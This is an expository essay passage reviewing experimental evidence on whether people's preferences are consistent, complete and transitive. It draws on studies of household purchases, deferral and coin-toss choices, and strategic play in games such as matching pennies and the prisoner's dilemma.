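Purchase records contain real decisions, but they make it harder to tell waste from changing needs. Crawford and Pless studied the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households, found an average efficiency of 0.51, and concluded that households waste almost half their day-to-day budgets. Their results differ from Echenique, Lee and Shum's mostly, they argue, because they had about 129 shopping days per household instead of 26 monthly totals. More choices give more chances to find a contradiction, and monthly totals can hide contradictions between days.

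But daily needs also vary more than monthly ones. Suppose a household runs out of soap on a day when soap costs $3 and paper towels cost $2, and runs out of paper towels on a day when the prices are reversed. If it buys what it needs each time, it violates WARP and has an efficiency of 0.67, though it may have wasted nothing. About 98 percent of the daily prices are also missing, because on any given day a household buys very few of the products it uses over the year. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a random draw from the prices observed for that product, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

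The paper argues that the contradictions don't merely reflect the use of daily data, because households who felt stressed or anxious made more consistent purchases than others in similar circumstances. This suggests that the index measures a real difference between households, but not that they waste half their spending.

Chen and colleagues tested whether consistency is a general ability by studying 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. Each customer made 22 choices between two risky accounts, and the researchers compared these with two years of the same person's purchases of meat and vegetables. Average efficiency was similar in the two settings, at 0.941 and 0.946. But the scores were uncorrelated, so a customer who was consistent in the experiment was no more likely than others to be consistent in the shop. Measuring a customer's consistency in the experiment therefore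 would not have helped an observer judge how far to trust predictions about that customer's shopping.

Scores correlated more strongly between similar tasks. Another 302 customers made choices about risk, food, and dividing money with another person. The correlations between their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. In the supermarket, correlations between food categories ranged from about zero to 0.17, and correlations between years ranged from 0.11 to 0.19.

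The high scores in the supermarket may be weaker evidence of stable preferences than they seem. Chen and colleagues kept each month's prices and budget but shuffled each customer's spending shares for meat and vegetables across months. If a customer's real choices reflected a stable ranking, they should usually be more consistent than the shuffled ones. By a conventional statistical standard, 77 percent of customers passed this test in the experiment but only 23 percent did in the supermarket. Tastes also varied with the season, as people bought relatively more vegetables in spring.

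A score that depends so much on chance would correlate poorly with any other score, even if people differed in a general ability to choose consistently. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measurement error may explain part of the result. They also suggest that consistency may consist of several skills, so a person could be good at shopping for food and bad at dividing tokens between accounts. In either case, an observer who wants to predict someone's purchases can't rely on how consistently she chose in an experiment about risk.

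## Experiments on whether people can rank every pair

People who have to choose will pick something whether or not they can rank the options. To test completeness, an experimenter therefore has to offer them another response, such as waiting or tossing a coin, and then find out why they use it.

Someone who avoids choosing may be unable to rank the options. But she may also be indifferent, she may like to randomise, or she may think the decision isn't worth the effort. These explanations predict different behaviour:

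| Why she avoids choosing | Would a slight improvement to one option settle it? | Would she pay for a coin toss? | Would higher stakes make her choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot rank the options | No | No | Not necessarily |
| Is indifferent | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Likes to randomise | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Finds thinking too costly | Not necessarily | Perhaps, to save effort | Yes |

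### Paying to wait

In 2006 the economists Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer gave people choices between a lottery and a sure amount, and let them postpone a choice for a week at a small cost. They counted two options as incomparable if the person would pay to postpone (*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, 2018). Someone with a settled preference has no reason to pay to wait, and neither does someone who is indifferent, since either option would do.

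People did pay to postpone the choice. But Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this shows incompleteness only if we assume that incompleteness is linked to a desire for flexibility. Someone who can rank the options might still pay, because she prefers the sure amount today but suspects that she will feel more adventurous next week. And the graduate who cannot rank law against the clarinet may refuse to pay, because she expects that she still won't be able to rank them in a week.

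*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues) compared people who had to choose between real goods with people who could pay a little to defer. When people could defer, the choices they made were generally more consistent. A model of incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than a model in which everyone has a complete ranking. We should expect this if people who cannot rank two options pick arbitrarily when they have to choose. But people with a complete ranking might also defer close decisions, where they would otherwise make the most mistakes.

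### Selecting several options

Another approach is to let people select more than one option. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 subjects each saw 50 menus of gift cards and could select as many options as they liked from each. The experimenter then drew one menu at random. A subject who had selected only some of its options could take one of those and keep all her cash, or switch to another option and lose some cash. If she had selected every option, she received one at random, so a subject with a favourite had a reason not to select the whole menu.

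Subjects selected both options on 16 percent of the two-option menus. For 100 of the 138 subjects, a ranking with or without ties explained at least 35 of their 50 selections. No ranking explained more than 25 selections for any of 10,000 simulated subjects who chose at random. For 83 of the 100 subjects, the ranking included at least one tie.

The graduate might select both careers because she is indifferent between them or because she cannot rank them. Her selections from other menus can distinguish these explanations. If she cannot rank the two careers and we add the better-paid law career, she will drop the original law career but keep the clarinet. If she were indifferent, she would keep both or drop both. A ranking with ties can therefore explain someone's selections only if she treats tied options alike whenever both are on the menu. This suggests that many of the ties in Gerasimou's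 experiment were real indifference, although allowing 15 mistakes could hide some incomparability.

### Letting a coin decide

Cettolin and Riedl offered 55 people 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the right colour. The chance of winning with urn A fell from 100 percent in the first choice to zero in the last, in steps of five percentage points. Urn B always had the same unknown mixture of colours. Each time, people could choose A, choose B or let a random device pick.

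Suppose someone thinks urn B is exactly as good as a 40 percent chance. She is indifferent when A also offers 40 percent, but she prefers A at 45 percent and B at 35, so she should use the random device at most once. If she uses it at 35, 40 and 45 percent, indifference can't explain all three choices, because a 5-point change in A's chance should have broken the tie.

Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 people who had made clearly bad choices, such as turning down a certain win. Of the other 35, 48 percent used the device more than once. When a new group was offered a certain €7.50 in place of urn B, only 10 percent did. Carelessness and a failure to notice five-point differences are therefore poor explanations for repeated use of the device.

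In a third group, the prize for urn B was €20 instead of €15. About 60 percent used the device more than once, and they tended to use it when urn A offered a higher chance of winning. Someone unsure of urn B's odds should behave this way, because the larger prize makes urn B comparable to better versions of urn A. If people had used the device to avoid thinking, the larger prize should have made them use it less. They used it slightly more on average, though the difference was not statistically significant.

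The remaining possibility is that people like randomising. Many models of choice under unknown odds assume certainty independence, which means mixing each of two options with the same known lottery doesn't change which one a person prefers. Under this axiom, someone with complete preferences never finds a coin toss between the urns better than both urns. Without it, she might prefer the coin toss because it makes her less dependent on urn B's unknown colours.

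*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) added an experiment to separate these explanations. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) explains that it measured how much people would pay to randomise, since someone who really prefers a coin toss should pay something for it. About half of all participants made choices that ruled out complete preferences with certainty independence. Of these, about half behaved as if they could not rank the urns, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations. So roughly a quarter of all participants showed signs of incomplete preferences that a taste for randomising did not explain.

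### Bets on which shape is larger

Halevy and colleagues wanted a test that does not depend on certainty independence or on people waiting. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger to win 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, so any difficulty comes from uncertainty about the sizes rather than conflicting tastes.

For each of the two bets, a student stated what chance of winning the prize would be as good as the bet. She could give one number or a range. The computer drew a chance at random. If it was above her range, she got a lottery with that chance of winning, and if it was below, she got the bet. If it fell within her range, she got one or the other by coin flip. In a separate question, she chose the left bet, the right bet, or a random draw between them with any probabilities she liked.

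Some answers are incompatible with complete preferences even for people who like to randomise. Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both bets.

1. When the lottery offers 55 percent, she lets a coin decide between it and the left bet. If she can rank the coin toss against the lottery, she must find the coin toss at least as good.
2. The same holds for the right bet.
3. If her preferences are convex, an equal mixture of these two coin tosses is also at least as good as the lottery.
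4. This mixture gives her the lottery half the time and a randomly picked bet the other half. One shape is larger, so a randomly picked bet wins half the time. Her overall chance is 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 50 = 52.5 percent.
5. A 52.5 percent chance of the prize would therefore be at least as good as a 55 percent chance of the same prize, which is absurd.

If she cannot rank the coin toss against the lottery, the argument fails at its first step. In that case, she is only using the coin to get past a choice she cannot make.

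Each student judged 12 pairs of shapes. In 53 percent of cases, the answers fitted expected utility with definite beliefs. In 41 percent, the student gave a range for at least one bet. In 43 percent of those cases, the answers could not satisfy all three of completeness, convexity and a weak form of transitivity.

Students randomised between the left and right bets in 63 percent of cases. Halevy and colleagues divided these by what could explain them:

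| Explanation | Share of cases with randomising |
|---|---|
| Indifference between the two bets | 32% |
| Complete preferences with a taste for mixing | 38% |
| Neither | 30% |

They attribute the last group to incomplete preferences and regard 30 percent as a lower limit, because people who cannot rank the bets may still give answers that fit one of the other explanations. The figure could also include some mistakes. But confusion about the rules probably isn't the main cause. Of the students who got at least four of five quiz questions right at the first attempt, 63 percent contradicted the assumptions at least once, compared with 73 percent of all students. Laziness is also an unlikely cause, since students took longer when their answers contradicted the assumptions.

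Two of the pairs show the difference between indifference and incomparability. One was a pair of squares, and the other was a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. Students were about equally accurate at identifying the larger shape (58 percent for the squares and 55 percent for the rectangles). But half of them valued both bets on the squares at exactly 50 percent, which suggests indifference, while only 18 percent did so for the rectangles. They also gave ranges more often for the rectangles (54 percent, against 32 percent for the squares). Squares can be compared by a single length, but rectangles have two, and each may favor a different rectangle, as income and enjoyment favor different options for the graduate.

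### Letting people say they don't know

The most direct way to find out whether people can rank every pair is to ask them, but they need a reason to answer carefully. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to provide one by changing how they paid for the answers. They told 639 people online that an algorithm would use their answers to estimate what they liked, then choose for them between two gambles they had not seen. For each of 50 pairs, people could rank one gamble above the other, rank them the same, or say they didn't know. The algorithm ignored the "don't know" answers, so a guess could only make its estimate worse.

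The gambles paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day was a verb. For example, one paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Thirty-nine percent of people said at least once that they didn't know. But across all participants, people gave this answer for only about 3 percent of pairs, and those who ever gave it did so for only about 7 percent.

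The method assumes that people understand and trust the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that someone with unusual beliefs about it might gain by answering dishonestly. Halevy and colleagues add that a person who likes to randomise cannot express this preference to the algorithm. Still, people seem to have used the answers sensibly. When both gambles in a pair were identical, 93 percent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. When the experimenters hid some of the payments from another 200 people and described others with deliberately awkward sums, 76 percent said at least once that they didn't know.

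Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness came from people's tastes, such as how much risk they were willing to take, rather than from uncertainty about the odds. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 percent left some pair unranked, compared with 43 percent of those who were unsure. In a version with known probabilities, 37 percent did. Gambles that people left unranked also tended to differ more in their payments than gambles they ranked as equal.

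The same people also faced all 50 pairs without the last two answers available. Forcing them to choose made their answers less consistent. Of the forced choices, 4.0 percent violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 percent of strict preferences when people were free not to choose (3.3 percent counting violations that involve ties). Pairs that the person had elsewhere ranked the same or left unranked were involved in 29 percent of the violations under forced choice and 22 percent of the transitive cases. Because these shares are close, incomparability and indifference seem to account for only a small part of the violations.

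### What the figure of 98 percent measures

Nielsen and Rigotti also report that up to 98 percent of people have incomplete preferences. This figure includes people who said they didn't know, and people who stated a strict preference when they didn't have to but chose the other gamble when forced to choose. People reversed 14 percent of their strict preferences in this way, and 95 percent of people did so at least once.

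People with complete preferences could also produce such a high figure. In Birnbaum's true-and-error model, someone with a complete ranking who gives the wrong answer one time in 20 contradicts herself on 9.5 percent of pairs. Over 45 pairs, she has about a 99 percent chance of contradicting herself at least once.

Nielsen and Rigotti report that reversals were most common on the pairs that other people most often left unranked, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 in the two halves of the experiment. This shows that some pairs are harder than others, but a hard pair could lead one person to say she doesn't know and another, who has a ranking, to make a mistake. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that random variation in people's choices could also cause the reversals. The 39 percent who said they didn't know are better evidence that some people can't rank every pair. That figure is close to the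 35 percent who, by their account, paid to defer in the experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues.

### Does practice produce a ranking?

If people can't rank two options only because they haven't thought about them enough, repetition should help. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) gives further results from the experiment in which practice made violations of transitivity less common. The 308 subjects saw each of 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. They could decline to choose from a menu, but if the computer then drew that menu for payment, they had to choose from it at the end and pay a fee of 50 cents or pence.

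| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a strict ranking and never deferred | 34% | 57.5% |
| Fitted a strict ranking, ignoring deferrals | 39% | 68.5% |
| Deferred at least once | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Practice made the choices more consistent but hardly changed how often people deferred. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that some people have what the economist Amartya Sen called assertive incompleteness, in which the options cannot be ranked even with more thought.

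The effort of thinking could also explain why deferral did not fall. Only one decision in 75 counted, so deferring cost less than a cent on average and usually meant the person never had to decide. Someone who skipped a menu to save effort in the first round could do the same in the last.

Two of the menus provide some evidence of this. In one, the first lottery gave a 30 percent chance of €10 and a 45 percent chance of €20, and the second gave a 40 percent chance of €9 and a 35 percent chance of €24. The other menu offered the same prizes with half the chance of winning each. Independence implies that anyone who cannot rank one pair cannot rank the other. Yet people deferred 59 times on the first menu and 192 times on the second, which had lower stakes and awkward probabilities such as 22.5 percent. Dohmen and Gerasimou accept that reluctance to make the effort may have contributed. Of the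 22 people who deferred every time they saw at least one menu, 20 did so on the second of these two.

Choosing differently from the same menu in different rounds is also weak evidence that people can't compare the options, because they may be indifferent between them. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested this possibility. Eighty people (26 percent) made all 75 decisions in line with a single ranking, and for 46 of them that ranking had to include ties.

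Others seem to have learned what they wanted. When someone chose one lottery from a pair in the first round and the other in the last, the experimenters asked which one they now preferred. People named their latest choice in 71 percent of these cases and said they didn't know in only 3.5 percent.

An observer who assumes that people can rank two simple lotteries will therefore rarely be wrong. Subjects left about 3 percent of pairs unranked in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment and deferred about 2 percent of decisions in Dohmen and Gerasimou's. The observer should be more cautious when the options are complicated or differ in several ways. None of these experiments offered a choice like that between careers, where incomparability seems most plausible and people have more reason to think hard before giving up on a ranking.

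## Does the evidence matter for predicting play in experimental games?

Most of the experiments on cycles and incomparability tested people making choices alone. A prediction about a game can fail even if every player's preferences are consistent. The observer may be wrong about what a player wants or what she expects the others to do, or the player may not pick the strategy that is best for her.

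### Putting a price on generosity

Players in experiments often cooperate or give money away when they could keep more for themselves, which some people call irrational. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether such generosity fits a consistent ranking. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student, and varied what a token was worth to each person. For example, a student might divide 60 tokens worth 10 cents each if she kept them and 20 cents each if she gave them away, and in another decision these values were reversed.

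A student would violate GARP if, for example, she chose $5 for herself and $2 for the other student when giving was cheap, but $2 for herself and $5 for the other student when giving was expensive. Each time, she had more than enough tokens to choose the other division.

Each student made eight or eleven decisions. Only 18 of the 176 violated GARP, and for 14 of those a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation. Three students (1.7 percent) had an efficiency index below 0.95. The test was fairly demanding, since 78 percent of simulated students who chose at random violated GARP with eight decisions, and 95 percent did with eleven. Andreoni and Miller also built artificial students by drawing each decision from a different real student's answers. About three quarters of these violated GARP with eight decisions, so the real students were not consistent merely because they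 all chose alike.

These results undermine the claim that generosity is irrational, at least if "rational" means having consistent preferences. They are weaker evidence that nobody's preferences are circular, because choices between only two goods (here, money for oneself and money for the other person) can't form a cycle unless two of the choices also contradict each other directly.

The students' preferences also differed widely. Seventy-six students followed one of three simple rules exactly. The table shows what each rule implies for 60 tokens, listing the student's own money first.

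| Rule | Students | Giving is cheap | Giving is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 40 | $6, $0 | $12, $0 |
| Make the payments equal | 25 | $4, $4 | $4, $4 |
| Give each token to whoever gains more from it | 11 | $0, $12 | $12, $0 |

An observer who knew only that all these students were consistent could not have predicted how much any of them would give. In a later experiment with many more prices, *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Kariv and Markovits, 2005) found a similar range of preferences, and people's choices again fitted those preferences well.

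Andreoni and Miller used the preferences they had estimated to predict behaviour in other games. In one of their earlier experiments, people played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and cooperated 20 percent of the time. The estimated preferences implied a rate between 6 and 22 percent, whereas purely selfish players would never cooperate. The range is wide, but the result shows that replacing an assumption about what people want can improve a prediction without giving up completeness or transitivity.

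Some students also wanted others to have less. In one session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of points and let 34 students choose how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If a student had 10 points and the other person had 130, choosing less than 10 cents cost the student a little and the other person much more. Eight of the 34 chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when they had fewer points than the other person. A theory that allows for generosity but not envy would mispredict those choices.

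### Changing one payoff in matching pennies

*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports a failure of Nash equilibrium that does not depend on generosity. Fifty students, in pairs, played three versions of matching pennies once each, with only the payoff x changing between versions. Payoffs are in cents, with Row's first.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
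|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | x, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Row: Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

As in the game between the photographer and the celebrity, Row should play Top half the time whatever x is, because Column's payoffs don't depend on x. Real players did not keep to that rate as x changed.

| x | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
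| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

These results don't count against transitivity. A Row player who prefers more money to less has complete and transitive preferences. For such a player, when x is 320, Top is better if the chance of Left is above one in eight. Since 16 percent of the column players chose Left, Top paid 85 cents on average and Bottom 74, so the 96 percent who played Top made the better choice. When x was 44, Bottom paid 48 cents on average and Top 43, and 92 percent played Bottom.

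These choices could not reveal a cycle either, because Row chooses between only two strategies in each version, and Top with a prize of 320 is a different option from Top with a prize of 44.

The prediction failed because equilibrium requires each player's choice frequencies to leave the other exactly indifferent between the two options. If slightly fewer column players had chosen Left when x was 320, Row would have done better with Bottom. The column players who chose Left earned 42 cents on average but would have earned 78 with Right. They may have misjudged what Row would do or chosen carelessly, but neither mistake requires inconsistent preferences.

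Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs with a similar game, in which row players still chose Top much more than half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

### Better strategies more often, but not always

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium, which allows for mistakes. Players choose better strategies more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best. Each player also takes the others' mistakes into account, so everyone's expectations about how often the others play each strategy are correct. In the usual version, a player with strategies A and B chooses A with probability

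p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is a strategy's expected utility and η measures how sensitive the player is to the difference. If η is zero, she chooses at random. As η grows, she becomes more and more likely to choose the better strategy.

This example uses the version of matching pennies with x = 320, treats each cent as one unit of utility, and sets η to 0.05. It assumes that Row expects Left 22 percent of the time.

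1. Top is worth 0.22 × 320 + 0.78 × 40 = 101.6.
2. Bottom is worth 0.22 × 40 + 0.78 × 80 = 71.2.
3. The difference is 30.4, and 0.05 × 30.4 = 1.52.
4. Row plays Top with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.52)) = 0.82.

If Column expects Row to play Top 82 percent of the time, then by the same formula Column plays Left 22 percent of the time, which is what Row expected. These probabilities are therefore an equilibrium. With x = 44 and the same η, Row plays Top 36 percent of the time and Column plays Left 64 percent of the time.

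Unlike Nash equilibrium, the theory predicts the direction of both changes correctly, but the predicted changes are too small. With x = 320, it predicts that Row plays Top at most about 85 percent of the time, whatever the value of η. This is because Column avoids Left more as Row plays Top more often, which reduces Row's gain from Top.

Quantal response equilibrium assigns each strategy a utility number, so a player's ranking of the strategies is complete and transitive. Her choices can still be inconsistent, because she sometimes picks a lower-ranked strategy by mistake. The model can't represent a circular preference, because no utility numbers can, although her individual choices may form a cycle by chance.

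Mistakes should be more common when they cost less, and another of Goeree and Holt's games fits this prediction. Two players each name a number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one also pays a penalty to the other. A player always earns more by undercutting the other by a cent, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 180. Although both groups of students presumably preferred more money to less, nearly 80 percent named 180 when the penalty was 180 cents, and about the same share named 300 when it was 5 cents.

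### Predicting thousands of games

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) compared theories on a much larger scale. They generated 2,416 two-player games in which each player had two strategies, and collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people online. Each person played 20 different games without seeing the results, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

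They scored each theory by how well it predicted the share of people who chose each strategy. A score of 0 means no better than guessing at random, and 100 means as good as a neural network trained on the same kind of data. (The paper calls this score "completeness", which has nothing to do with complete preferences.)

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22 |
| One step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion, the same in every game | 82 |
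| Two steps of reasoning, with noise that depends on the game | 96 |
| Number of steps also depends on the game | 97 |

A player who takes one step of reasoning assumes that the other will choose at random, and responds to that. A player who takes two steps assumes that the other takes one. This idea also helps explain how people play matching pennies. When x is 320, a row player who takes one step expects 180 on average from Top and 60 from Bottom, and so plays Top. A column player who takes two steps foresees this and plays Right. Most of Goeree and Holt's students chose these strategies.

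The improvement from 82 to 96 comes largely from letting noise vary between games. People responded less reliably to differences in expected utility when a game required more steps of reasoning or involved harder trade-offs between strategies. Zhu and colleagues combined these and other features into a complexity index. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer to choose in games with a higher index and were less sure they had chosen well. Both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

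All the models in the table assign a utility to every payoff, which rules out circular or incomplete preferences. The best one still comes within 3 points of a network without this restriction. So in these games, an observer would gain far more from a better account of reasoning and mistakes than from dropping completeness or transitivity.

This result has limited scope. The outcomes were small sums of money, which are about as easy to rank as outcomes can be. The researchers left out every game that has an equilibrium only if players randomise, including matching pennies. And because they predicted the choices of groups, one person's cycles could have cancelled out another's. Some of what the models count as noise might be incomparability, since we would expect people to have trouble ranking their options when the trade-offs are hard.

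### Measuring what players want before they play

A more direct approach is to ask players what they want and what they expect, then see whether their choices fit their answers. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, did this with 100 students and eight games in which each player had three strategies. Before each game, students ranked all possible pairs of payments and estimated how many of the ten players in the other role would choose each strategy. Both answers stayed on the screen while they chose their own strategy.

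When the same two pairs of payments appeared in more than one game, students ranked them in the same order 95 percent of the time, but their play was much harder to predict.

| Prediction | Share of choices it gets right |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (games with only one) | 27% |
| Best strategy given the student's expectations and own payments | 54% |
| Best strategy given the student's expectations and own ranking | 57% |

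Nash equilibrium predicted students' choices less accurately than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Taking students' expectations into account improved accuracy a lot, but using their rankings instead of their own payments added only three percentage points. Using rankings helped more for the 44 students who disliked unequal payments, raising accuracy from 54 to 61 percent.

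That leaves 43 percent of choices unexplained, far more than we would expect from a 5 percent rate of inconsistent rankings. Students made serious mistakes less often than minor ones, as quantal response equilibrium predicts. But some of the 43 percent may not be mistakes, because the calculation treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from eighth to ninth, and a ranking alone does not show how strongly a student prefers one outcome to another.

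*Epistemic Experiments* (Healy 2024) avoids this problem by measuring players' utilities. Players compared each outcome of the game with a gamble between a very good outcome and a very bad one, and stated what chance of the very good outcome would make the gamble just as good. They also stated how likely they thought the other player was to choose each strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got $10 if both cooperated and $5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $15 and the other player got $1.

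Of the 144 players whose answers Healy could classify, 110 (76 percent) chose the strategy that their own utilities and expectations favoured. Of the 45 who cooperated, 21 went against their answers. For 18 of those 21, defecting was better by their own utilities whatever the other player did, so wrong expectations can't explain their choice. Healy suggests that they valued the act of cooperating and not just its results. If so, their preferences may be consistent, and the mistake is describing the outcomes only by how much money each player gets.

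Healy found no correlation between acting against one's stated preferences in one game and doing so in another, so this was not a stable trait. Players also did it much less often when one of them could see the other's move before choosing, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in dealing with uncertainty about the other player.

Neither experiment could detect cycles or unranked outcomes, because Alempaki and colleagues asked for a ranking and Healy asked for numbers. A player who could not compare two outcomes still had to put them in some order. Experimenters also can't test a player's preferences between strategies by offering her different sets to choose from. As Healy points out, adding or removing a strategy changes the game, and therefore what the other player may do.

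No well-known experiment seems to have tested whether people's preferences over a set of outcomes are cyclic or incomplete and then had the same people play a game with those outcomes. Healy knew of only one earlier study that had asked players for their preferences over a game's outcomes. An experimenter could start with people who repeatedly show the same cycle among three lotteries, then let another player decide which two of the lotteries they choose between. A ranking would predict their choice correctly for at most two of the three pairs, and its error rate would depend on how often the other player offered the pairs it gets wrong.
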